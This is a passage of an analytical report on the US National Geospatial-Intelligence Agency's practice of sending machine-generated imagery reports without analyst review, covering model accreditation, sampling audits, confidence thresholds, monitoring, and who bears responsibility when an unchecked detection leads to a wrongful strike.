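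## Testing and sampling in place of item-by-item review

If analysts no longer check each report, NGA has to control errors by testing the model before use and checking some of its output afterwards. Bolt factories do much the same when their engineers approve a machine and then measure only a few bolts from each batch.

Testing can measure how many objects a detector misses, which an analyst who sees only the detector's reports cannot do. A tester can run the launcher detector on images that contain 1,000 launchers at known positions and count both misses and false alarms. If the detector finds 900, its recall on images like those is 90 percent, give or take two percentage points. That estimate may not hold for new images, which can differ from the test images, and an adversary may try to deceive the detector. Sampling is more reliable for factory-made bolts because they are nearly identical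 and no adversary is trying to spoil them.

### How NGA approves a model

NGA's approval programme, the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), was announced as a pilot by Whitworth on 30 August 2024. In a press release a few days later, NGA (2024) defined accreditation as an evaluation of "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". By that definition, assessors judge how developers built and tested a model. NGA does not appear to have published a minimum precision or recall, so a detector that is wrong a third of the time might conceivably pass if its developers had tested it thoroughly and reported the result honestly.

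The pilot covers the whole national system for producing GEOINT, including the military services, combatant commands, companies, universities and foreign partners, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024). DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reports that it also covers generative AI, although Whitworth said it was aimed more at visual models. He hoped the rest of the Defense Department would eventually adopt the approach.

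Accreditation assesses a model's quality but does not settle whether an analyst must review its output. "We're not addressing autonomy necessarily," Whitworth said in Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024). "We're addressing just the quality of the model." NGA must therefore decide separately which accredited models may send products without review, and it has not explained how.

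By May 2025 the agency had written criteria for an "NGA model card", a short document that describes a model's purpose, training data and test results. NGA has not released the criteria or a completed card. To be useful to a commander, a card for the launcher detector would have to give recall and false-alarm rates separately for each type of launcher, sensor, terrain and season. Maven's reported score for tanks in snow in 2024 was half its overall score, so a card that gave only the overall score would have misled a brigade in winter.

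Whitworth announced the first two accreditations in his keynote that month. NGA Maven used one of the models, and another intelligence agency had developed the other. Thirteen days later he spoke about products "not touched by human hands", but did not say whether accredited models had made them. Maven probably needs more than one model to find all its types of object, so some of the detections NGA received each day likely came from models it had not yet accredited.

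Whitworth promised that the process would be swift and "not like an onerous authority-to-operate", the security approval that a government computer system needs before it can run on a network. These approvals often take months.

### The 90-day campaign of 2026

In 2026 NGA invited companies to have their computer-vision models accredited, reportedly in 90 days. The figure comes from a SpaceNews article, republished by ISS Tracker, about a speech that NGA's deputy director, Markham, gave on 3 May. The article described "a 90-day process to validate algorithms" but did not quote Markham or an NGA document for the number.

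SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026), a report on the same day's events, says the campaign would run through 21 July. Ninety days before that is 22 April, less than two weeks before the speech, so the 90 days may well be the length of the whole campaign rather than the time NGA needs to test one model. Neither article explains what the tests involve.

According to SpaceNews, an accredited model counts as vetted for operational use, which could help its maker win government contracts. Treating the model as vetted for operational use goes further than NGA's 2024 definition. A buyer at an Arctic command might take the accreditation as proof that the model works there, even if the developers tested it only on desert images.

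The programme was still active in the summer of 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies* describes a July request for information from companies that builds on NGA's accreditation work. NGA does not appear to have announced the campaign's results or any accreditation since the first two, so the number of accredited models in late 2026 is unknown.

NGA also wants to buy software faster. Its Rapid Capabilities Office is supposed to cut purchase times from years to weeks, and Bredenkamp said the office will take more risk, according to Via Satellite. If testing does take 90 days, it could become the slowest part of a purchase, and managers will be tempted to shorten it.

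Models that soldiers train themselves are a harder problem. A 90-day test is too slow for a unit that uses GAMBLER to build its own detectors. NGA could instead accredit the training software and the tests that every new model must pass, then automatically approve each model made that way. NGA's definition of accreditation would allow this because it emphasizes procedures. But then nobody outside the unit would have examined either the detection or the model that made it.

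### What a sampling audit can establish

Testing a model before use measures its performance on old images. NGA's staff could measure its current performance by checking a random sample of the products it is sending.

Suppose auditors draw 300 products at random, compare each with its image and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and at any higher error rate it would be lower. The auditors can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 percent. This is an example of the rule of three, which says that if *n* random products contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95 percent confidence is about 3 ÷ *n*.

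| Random products checked, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors that could remain in a million products | Work at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 | half an hour |
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 hours |

The limit on the error rate hardly depends on how many products NGA sends, as long as the sample is a small part of them. A large producer can therefore audit its output with relatively little work. Six or seven analysts could check 3,000 products in a day. Even so, a limit of 0.1 percent would allow up to 1,000 wrong products in every million.

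The rule of three applies only to a sample with no errors, which detectors rarely produce. In the launcher example, about 195 of 300 randomly chosen reports would be right, so the auditors could estimate the detector's precision at 60 to 70 percent. A sample of 3,000 would narrow the range to 63 to 67 percent. Error-free samples are more plausible for simpler steps, such as whether the software put the right classification marking on a report.

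These figures assume that the auditors make no mistakes. If they catch only 80 percent of errors, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.25 percent, and if they catch half, the limit is about 2 percent. NGA could help auditors catch more errors by giving them more time than an analyst on shift would get and a second image from a different sensor.

The products in the sample also have to be independent. If NGA checks ten detections from each of 30 images, and a model tends to get every detection in an image right or every one wrong, the 300 checks provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones. In the worst case, finding no errors shows only that the error rate is below 10 percent.

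To estimate recall, auditors have to search places where the detector reported nothing, because a missed launcher never becomes a product and an audit of products cannot find it. This search is slow when the object is rare. If one place in a thousand holds a launcher, the detector in the example misses ten launchers among more than 99,000 places without a report. Auditors who search 3,000 of those places have about a three in four chance of finding none of the ten. They would learn far more by running the detector on images of bases where other evidence, such as an intercepted message or a later photograph, shows that launchers were present.

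### Failures that a random sample misses

A low average error rate can hide a complete failure on something rare. Suppose NGA sends 100,000 products a week, 200 of them about one type of mobile radar, and the model is wrong about that radar every time. A random sample of 300 products has a 55 percent chance of including none of the 200. If all the other products are correct, the overall error rate is 0.2 percent, so the auditors could truthfully report that it is below 1 percent, even though a pilot planning a route around those radars would be relying on wrong reports.

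With a larger random sample, NGA would probably find the failure, since 3,000 products would include about six on the radar. NGA could check fewer products by stratifying, which means dividing the products into groups and drawing a fixed number from each. Thirty of the radar reports would show that the model was failing. Even if the model were wrong only a tenth of the time, a sample of 30 would include at least one error 96 percent of the time. The auditors must then weight each group by its real share of the products when they calculate the overall error rate, because they have deliberately checked a disproportionate number of the rare ones.

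Stratifying the sample by command would also have exposed the grain trailers. In that example, most of the launchers reported to one command were trailers, while most of those reported to the other nine were real. Sampling 30 reports from each command, the same 300 in total, would have turned up about 25 errors for the command with the trailers and about three for each of the others.

The method requires more checks as the groups multiply. Ten object types in ten regions, with three kinds of sensor and four seasons, make 1,200 groups, and checking 30 products from each means checking 36,000. Some groups won't have 30 products to check. Whoever chooses the groups will also base them on failures that people have already thought of. A table of regions and seasons is unlikely to isolate a model's failure on launchers parked on wet asphalt at dawn, for example. NGA would do well to keep part of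 each audit purely random, and to add a group for sites where an error would do the most harm, such as those near schools and hospitals.

NGA has not said publicly whether it audits samples of its machine-generated products. The overview on its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page does not mention audits, though a short public page might leave them out.

### Thresholds and routing

The simplest way to prevent errors before reports are sent is to raise the confidence threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the launcher detector's false-alarm rate from 0.5 to 0.1 percent and its recall from 90 to 75 percent. If 1 percent of the places have launchers, the detector reports 750 real launchers and 99 false ones. The analyst's check left the same number of false reports but kept 855 real launchers. However, the stricter threshold adds no delay. If half of the launchers drive away while the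 analyst works, the analyst delivers about 428 useful reports, compared with 750 from the stricter threshold.

NGA hasn't published its thresholds or said whether they differ between warning and targeting. In July 2026 it asked companies for software that would find changes on the Earth's surface and give each a confidence score, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Seeks AI-Powered Tech for Global GEOINT Change Detection*. With those scores, NGA or its readers could set a threshold, but the request isn't evidence that either has done so.

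NGA could also send confident detections immediately and route uncertain ones to analysts, which is a form of exception review. Suppose 700 of the 1,395 launcher reports have high scores and 95 percent of those are right. Software sends those 700 immediately, and analysts check the other 695, rejecting the same shares of false and real launchers as before. Commanders then receive reports of about 888 real launchers and 127 false ones, a precision of about 87 percent, compared with 90 percent when analysts check everything. Analysts check about half as many reports, and most reports of real launchers reach commanders without waiting for review.

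The result depends on the scores being good, and a convincing decoy would score high and never reach an analyst. NGA could catch some of these errors by also sending analysts a random share of the high-scoring detections.

Baker's account in MeriTalk and NGA's overview show that software at the agency routes images to people, but neither mentions holding back uncertain detections until an analyst has checked them.

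### Noticing a change and correcting the record

Conditions change after a model is approved, so NGA also needs to know when a detector starts to fail. Software can pick up some signs of failure without correct answers to compare against, by tracking detections per image and the average confidence score and raising an alarm when either moves far from its usual range. For a warning agency, the alarm is ambiguous. If a detector that usually reports 500 launchers a week reports 900, snow may be causing false detections or an army may be mobilising, and an analyst has to open the images to find out which.

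The best public example of monitoring comes from the people who receive the detections. Operators of the Maven Smart System in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had degraded, according to a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology summarised in Via Satellite (2024). The study treats this as justified scepticism learned from experience. This is encouraging, but a unit that has just arrived in a region has little basis for noticing a decline.

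NGA could monitor its own models by comparing their detections with analysts' observations of the same images, which it already feeds back into its AI systems. The comparison would show where a model's performance was declining. Baker did not mention this use when he described the feedback. The comparison would also be impossible for images that analysts no longer look at, where monitoring matters most.

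When NGA finds a fault, it has to notify everyone who received the affected reports. That requires a record of which model version made each product and who received it. NGA already does something similar for its nautical charts, publishing a weekly *Notice to Mariners* with corrections that navigators know they have to apply. The system works because each chart has an edition number and ships use the same chart for years. But a detection may be useless within an hour, and by then someone may have copied its coordinates into a target list that has no link back to NGA. There is no public account of NGA withdrawing a batch of machine-generated products, or of a procedure for doing so.

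### Who tests the tester

AGAIM is more independent for some models than for others. When NGA accredits a model from a company or another intelligence agency, the assessors did not build it. When it accredits a model for its own Maven programme, the agency runs the programme, judges the model and wants the result soon. An NGA announcement made its chief AI officer, Munsell, responsible for both AGAIM and recommending new uses of AI. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Developing AI Standards to Manage Growing Space Data* reports that the agency later created several AI positions, including a separate director for AI standards. A separate director should find it easier to reject a model, but still works for NGA.

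Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to be independent of the programmes it examines, largely because it did not trust the military services to judge their own weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He said that a review had found redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, and he believes a smaller office can oversee them.

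Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, objected that the cut would damage oversight, and Toh and Ayoub make a similar criticism. This criticism applies more strongly to weapons and command software than to NGA's detectors, because the office concentrates on major systems and was never likely to test each new version of a vision model. The cut mainly reduces the chance that an outside tester will examine the whole process, from the satellite image to the detector to the officer who accepts a target.

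A second tester outside NGA could add to the approval delays that Pierson criticises. The tester could avoid much of the extra delay by keeping a standing set of images with known contents and automatically running each new model version on it. The developers must never see the set, or they will tune their models to it, and the tester must keep adding recent images from new places.

The Energy Department's national laboratories are plausible candidates for this job. Many of their staff hold security clearances, and Sandia has already studied how people respond to a detector's mistakes. SpaceWatch.Global reports that representatives of the laboratories said at the GEOINT Symposium in May 2026 that the laboratories reduce the risks of new technology and do not compete with industry. Neither NGA nor the laboratories appear to have announced such an arrangement.

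## Who answers for a report no analyst has checked

Tests and audits give NGA an error rate across thousands of reports, but that rate can't show investigators who is responsible for a particular report that leads to a death. Since 2004, some philosophers have argued that when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Whether this is true at NGA depends partly on what "responsible" means.

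### A drilling truck and a missile

Suppose a command at war has asked NGA to look for mobile missile launchers. At 2:00 one morning a satellite photographs a village. NGA's detector marks one launcher beside a barn, with a score of 0.91, and at 2:08 software sends out the detection under the "machine-generated GEOINT" label. It appears at the command as one of forty dots on a map. A targeting officer accepts it at 2:20, and the commander approves a strike, though nobody at NGA or the command has opened the image. At 2:45 a missile destroys a truck that drills water wells and kills four people asleep in the barn. The truck's mast folds flat over the cab and looks much like a missile canister from above.

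The relatives of the dead might want an explanation of why the report said "launcher". They might want to know who was at fault, meaning who did something wrong and could have done otherwise. Or they might want a sanction, such as a dismissal, a court-martial or a payment from a contractor.

People use "accountability" for several things, including fault, explanation and sanctions, and one can exist without the others. The US Navy often removes a captain whose ship has run aground, even if he was asleep and had left competent officers in charge, so he can be sanctioned with little fault. In August 2021 an American drone strike, which Kraus notes did not involve Maven, killed ten civilians in Kabul. The Air Force's inspector general publicly explained how the mistake happened, but the Pentagon punished nobody.

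### Is there a responsibility gap?

The argument that unreviewed reports leave nobody responsible has three premises:

1. Somebody must answer for every report that NGA sends.
2. Only a person who examined a report can answer for it.
3. Nobody examined this report.

If all the premises hold, someone must answer for the report NGA sent, but no one can. The third premise is true in the case of the drilling truck, though it would be false if the targeting officer had opened the image. The others are more doubtful.

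The claim that only an examiner can answer rests on the old idea that people don't deserve blame for things they could neither foresee nor control. Andreas Matthias (2004) applied this idea to AI in *The Responsibility Gap*. When an ordinary machine does harm, the fault lies with an operator who misused it or a maker who built it badly. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could predict. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to an autonomous weapon that kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that neither the programmer nor the commanding officer nor the machine itself could fairly be blamed. Because he thought a war can be fought justly only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded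 that using such weapons would be wrong.

NGA's detector is an easier case because it doesn't fire weapons, and two people made decisions between its output and the missile. Matthias worried most about machines that keep learning while in use. An accredited NGA model apparently stays at the version that passed accreditation, so engineers can run it again on the same image and get the same box. A GAMBLER model that a unit retrains every few days is closer to the machines Matthias worried about.

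Nobody could have foreseen that this truck would score 0.91, but NGA could foresee that mistakes like this would happen. Anyone who knew the detector's precision in the launcher search knew that about a third of its reports would be false. Someone who knew that can't excuse a false report by saying they didn't know which reports were false.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) rejects the argument at a similar point, its assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He argues that superiors can control an outcome through their orders even when somebody or something else carries them out. By that standard, the official who decides that launcher reports need no review has a good deal of control. The analyst in the launcher search caught four in five false alarms, so an analyst would probably have saved the people in the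 barn, unless drilling trucks are harder to recognise than the other false alarms.

This shows that somebody is responsible for the policy, but not that the policy was wrong. Skipping review can be reasonable when launchers move quickly, and the official might still be able to defend the decision after four deaths. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) think it is tolerable for nobody to be at fault in such a case. No engineer can guarantee that a bridge will never fall. If society sets a sensible limit on the risk and the engineers meet it, a collapse may be nobody's fault, and what matters is whether the risk falls fairly on the people exposed to it. On this view, the first premise asks too much, and NGA needs to answer for its practice as a whole rather than for every report.

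That argument is convincing for a weekly count of railcars but much less so for the village. People who cross a bridge benefit from it, and usually their own government sets the safety standard. The people in the barn had no say in NGA's standard, and they benefited only if faster reports make war safer for villagers in general.

Explaining a mistaken report is easier than assigning fault for it, because nobody needs to have examined the report at the time. An analyst can open the image the next morning and see a drilling truck. Engineers can then digitally remove the mast and run the detector again. If the score falls from 0.91 to 0.2, the mast was probably the cause. But the engineers' explanation comes after the strike, whereas an analyst who had written the report could have given reasons beforehand, when a sceptical commander might have asked for them. The engineers' method also works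 only if NGA kept the image and the exact version of the model. The difficulty of explaining these reports is therefore mostly due to missing records, which NGA could fix fairly cheaply.

Putting an analyst back could close the gap in fault, but Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) gives a reason to be wary. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can be blamed for its failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Public accounts dwelt on their errors more than on the designs that had left them confused.

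A reviewer with 72 seconds and a cropped picture would formally satisfy the second premise. NGA would have a name to give investigators, but the people in the barn would be hardly any safer. The targeting officer in the invented case is already in this position. He is a real reviewer only if he had the full image, enough time to look at it, and the freedom to say no. Officers who get a phone call from a superior after rejecting a third of their queue will soon reject less.

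### From the developer to the targeting officer

Suppose the company that trained the detector noticed in testing that drilling trucks scored high. Its engineers were at fault if they left this out of the model card. If they reported it, they were not to blame by Sparrow's own reasoning, because he held that once makers admit that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway.

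American law on military equipment is similar. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash, the Supreme Court protected contractors from lawsuits over a design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A written warning about drilling trucks could therefore protect the company legally as well as morally, though courts have not settled how the rule applies to a trained model. Relatives abroad who sued the US government would face another obstacle, because the law that allows such suits makes an exception for combat.

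The next party to consider is the contractor that runs the display, because in this case the label disappeared when the detection became a dot. The contractor is at fault if the government asked for the label to stay attached. Otherwise, the government is at fault for not asking. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* points out that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the Army, and argues that such arrangements discourage the military from building its own technical knowledge. If so, investigators might depend on the company to reconstruct what the officer saw, even though the company has an interest in the answer.

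The official who accredited the model would be at fault for passing it without any tests on farm and construction vehicles. If it was tested on them, the official can truthfully say that accreditation covered the model's quality and that somebody else decided to send its output without review. The NGA director is therefore the most important person to question on the producing side. A director who approved the policy knowing the error rate has a reasonable defence if they made sure that a person would check any detection before a strike, but a poor one if they let detections go into target lists without arranging for that check. The director is also at fault if nobody at NGA made the decision and the practice grew as the software improved.

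The "machine-generated" label makes the commander's position worse. If an ordinary NGA report is wrong, he can say that he relied on a trained analyst, as commanders do every day. When a report is labeled machine-generated, he knows that he may be the first person able to catch an error. The label therefore shifts some of the duty to verify onto him, though he doesn't have the analysts or their reference pictures.

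The commander has a better excuse if the label never reached him. The targeting officer is then the only person who could have known that no analyst had checked the report. If the officer saw the label and told the commander that NGA had confirmed a launcher, he was at fault. If he saw only a dot, without the label, and accepted it as quickly as his superiors expected, he seems much more like the operators Elish describes.

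These people may all have acted reasonably. The developer may have expected NGA's assessors to find any weakness, and the assessors may have expected a human check before a strike. The commander may have assumed that NGA would not send out anything so unreliable. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Large organisations had the problem long before they used detectors, but the detector makes it worse by removing the analyst, whose name was once on the judgement.

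| Person | Record an investigator would need | What the record would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results by vehicle type and terrain, with dates | Whether the company knew about drilling trucks and said so |
| Display contractor | The screen as the officer saw it, and the contract's terms on labels | Whether the label was visible, and whose choice that was |
| Accrediting official | The approval, with the regions and uses it covered | Whether the command used the model outside those limits |
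| NGA director | A signed decision on which products skip review, with the expected error rate | Whether the policy was reasonable given what NGA knew |
| Commander | The target file, with the time of each step | Whether he had time to have somebody open the image |
| Targeting officer | The queue, the time spent on each candidate and the number rejected | Whether he had a real chance to say no |

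NGA does not appear to have said publicly whether it keeps these records or who signs the decision to skip review. The simplest improvement would be to name one official for each type of unreviewed product who could explain why nobody had checked a given detection, though not the detection itself.

### Positive identification and the duty to verify

NGA supplies positive identifications, and an officer with authority to order a strike decides whether to act on them. The rules of engagement for each operation set out how certain the military must be and who may decide, and most of these rules are secret. The card that American ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003 defined positive identification as a "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one. It isn't publicly known whether a detection that no analyst has seen can count as a positive identification by NGA. Counting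 it as one would be hard to defend if the detector is wrong a third of the time.

The law of war puts the duty to verify on the people who use the report. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since July 2023 the Defense Department has also told commanders, in its *Law of War Manual*, to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available indicates otherwise. An NGA official who sends out a launcher report is usually neither planning nor deciding on an attack, so this duty falls mainly on the command. The duty exists with or without the label, but the label makes it harder for the command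 to claim that somebody else had already verified the target.

Feasibility depends on the time and equipment at hand. The command received the report thirty-seven minutes before the strike, and opening an image takes about one minute. It would be hard to argue that the command couldn't have opened the image, unless it had no access to it or had good reason to think that the launcher was about to fire.

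Failing in this duty rarely leads to a criminal trial. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because investigators found that the crew hadn't known it was a hospital. People in intelligence agencies sometimes face sanctions too. American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after the CIA chose the target, relying partly on outdated maps from NGA's predecessor. The CIA later dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. Those officers could be identified because they had chosen a location and failed to check it. In the drilling-truck case, the nearest equivalent at NGA is whoever decided that such reports could go out unchecked.

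### A directive about weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the best-known American policy on machines and killing, barely covers reports that no analyst has checked. It governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. An NGA report is not a weapon system, and a missile is not an autonomous weapon when a person launches it at coordinates a person has accepted.

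Even for weapons, the directive's standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst's explanation that this doesn't require manual control, so someone may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Several senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Under a standard like this, the officer who accepted the dot exercised judgement over the use of force, whether or not he opened the image.

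According to Kraus, General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in support of Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and expected all of this to become automated eventually. If the software is part of a weapon in practice, a rule that applies only to the last machine in the chain does not cover the step where the drilling truck was labeled a launcher.

The directive may soon change. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered an update by 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published. The memorandum praises an "unbroken chain of command and accountability", but it makes commanders and agency heads answerable specifically for protecting civil liberties and Americans' privacy, which does not cover a false report about a village abroad. A week after the memorandum appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce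 the risks of any revision that cut testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about how it applies the directive.

### What Congress has required

Congress writes most of its rules for the military into the annual defence authorization act. The act for fiscal year 2026 gives Congress more information about autonomous weapons but does little about machine-made intelligence. Section 1061 (U.S. Congress, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*) requires the defence secretary to notify Congress of waivers under that directive. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the notice must be unclassified, give a reason and arrive within 30 days. NGA needs no waiver to send a detection, so the section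 would not apply.

Section 1533 is more useful. It requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Major systems are those with at least 500 users a year, a threshold the Maven Smart System easily exceeds. A detector that feeds Maven is harder to classify, because most people who rely on the detector never open it. Congress also set no minimum level of performance. Section 6602 is closer to NGA's work. According to ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, it calls for tracking and evaluating AI across the intelligence agencies and documenting what the systems can and can't do. That documentation would help investigators examine the roles of the developer and the accrediting official, but it wouldn't show who skipped the review.

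The drafts of the 2027 act go further. The House text would make the Pentagon write rules for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including the development of targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change", which suggests how little the present directive covers. A launcher detection bound for a target list would probably fall under the new rules. The House version would also require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. In the drilling-truck case, those procedures would identify the commander but nobody at NGA.

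The Senate committee's version focuses more on evidence. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it would let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. For the drilling truck, that could preserve the image, score and model version needed for an explanation. It is uncertain how far the requirement would apply to an intelligence agency's detector, since the text is mainly about weapons and military AI.

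The Senate committee would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. If an officer at another command had opened an image the week before, recognised a drilling truck and rejected the dot, a shared record of that near miss could have warned everybody else. Without it, the rejected dot might be the only trace. The House Armed Services Committee has its own provision for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

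None of this was law by mid-November 2026. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain after elections that gave Democrats control of both chambers from January.

### Whitworth and "the bad drop"

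Whitworth raised the problem of blame years before he announced the label. According to Manson's book, he challenged Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who founded Project Maven, about "the bad drop", a strike that goes wrong, and about facing a congressional hearing. Whitworth became NGA's director in 2022. Kraus writes that the agency absorbed much of Maven that year, and that Whitworth, who had been a pointed sceptic of the project, was fully sold on it within a few years.

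Whitworth's old challenge applies well to his later policy. He has also argued that somebody in government always decides whether a product is acceptable. At a hearing on the drilling truck, an NGA director could show that the model had passed accreditation and that the product carried a label. Members of Congress would then ask who had made that decision and what error rate that person had accepted. A director who knew both could give a respectable answer, even if the committee disagreed with the decision.

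Congress might struggle to find this out for itself. Kraus reports that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has for years been exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests. The intelligence committees can see classified material, but the victims' relatives can't. A report of 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests what an outside inquiry might find. Its staff questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which may not include any of NGA's. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that officials on four of the ten projects said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three didn't know whether anybody would monitor the system continuously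 after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Some projects were at an early stage, which excuses part of this, but a project that nobody monitors will have few records to show a committee.

Critics object that automation removes several people from the process. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another's work, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer. This is somewhat too pessimistic about NGA's detectors, because anyone with the image can at least see whether the answer was right. The objection is stronger for a system that ranks targets, because there may be no image to compare with the ranking.

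Officials and supporters of Maven reply that delay and human error kill people too. A member of the Maven team claimed that the ten civilians in Kabul would have lived if the project's AI had reached military drones sooner, and another told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, Hegseth similarly argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The claim about Kabul can't be tested, and the claim that a machine can't be worse than a human is false as a general rule, since a detector can be much worse than a person in snow. But if unreviewed reports led to fewer wrongful deaths overall, that would be a strong reason to send them without an analyst's signature.

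That would justify the policy, but NGA would still have to explain its failures. Records that identify who was at fault would also show whether the policy was saving lives, so officials who believe it is have good reason to want them. The strike on the girls' school in Iran shows how slowly answers can come without such records. In the text of a spring 2026 interview preserved by Stealth Edit Watch, NPR said that AI's role was unconfirmed and that the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven had played any part. Investigators could have settled that question early with a record linking every target to the detections and people behind it.

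## What imagery analysts do instead

After a mistaken strike, NGA needs an analyst who can recognise a drilling truck in an image. It needs the same skill to test its models and audit their output. NGA's leaders say that automation will give skilled analysts better work to do, but others worry that it will leave the agency with fewer of them.

### The roles officials describe

By "coaches and mentors" for the models, Whitworth meant above all his most experienced staff. At the AI+ Expo, according to Freedberg (2025), he asked who could refine the models better than people who have served more than 40 years. "We're not fearful about whether it replaces people's jobs," he added. Coaching a model would mostly mean deciding which objects it must tell apart, labelling the difficult examples and correcting its mistakes.

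In June 2026, Baker described a version of this that he called a "virtuous data cycle". Analysts' observations become structured data, which NGA feeds back into its AI systems, according to MeriTalk. At the airfield with 20 aircraft, an analyst might delete the detector's six false alarms, add the two aircraft it missed and note that the jets at the north end have no engines. Software would store each change with a type, place and time, and engineers could train the next model on that data.

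The cycle improves the model only if the analyst examines the image independently. An analyst who accepts three of the false alarms and overlooks the two missing aircraft would give the next model three sheds labelled as aircraft and two aircraft labelled as empty tarmac. When a product goes out without review, NGA gets no corrections from it to train the next model. As more products go out this way, NGA has a greater need for some analysts to keep reading images from scratch.

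Whitworth also wanted analysts to spend more time on warning, which he called "the big behemoth for us" in an interview with Defense One. He lost sleep over threats that he or his analysts might miss. Warning requires a baseline, a record of what is normal at each place, so that somebody notices a truck where none belongs or a weapons plant that has gone quiet. Whitworth hoped that new Maven models would also spot such anomalies. Software might then flag the quiet plant, and an analyst would have to work out whether it had closed for a holiday or moved production underground.

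Mapping analysts' new job is largely to correct machine output. The system that NGA asked industry about in March 2026 would extract buildings and roads automatically and provide confidence scores to guide analysts as they validate and correct the results. Defence Blog reports that NGA wanted at least 90 percent accuracy, and 99 percent for certain features. In a city of 100,000 buildings, 90 percent accuracy could leave 10,000 errors. Fixing them at a minute each would take about 167 hours, plus the time to find them. Officials partly justified automation by saying that people get tired and miss things when they watch screens all day, but checking thousands of building outlines is also monotonous.

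At a forum on personnel software in April 2026, Jay Harless, NGA's director of human development, said there were missions for which the agency would never use AI, such as final assessments and decision making, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA taking cautious approach to AI adoption in human resources* (2026). The article does not say whether an aircraft count sent straight to a commander is a final assessment. If it is, NGA had already used AI for that purpose in the products Whitworth announced in 2025.

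### Who draws the boxes

Contractors do much of the coaching. In September 2024, NGA asked for bids on Sequoia, a data-labelling contract worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years, which it called its largest labelling effort to date (NGA, 2024). The contract supports Maven, language models and software for automating office processes, and is open to other parts of the Defense Department. The maximum averages about $101 million a year over seven years, but NGA may spend much less.

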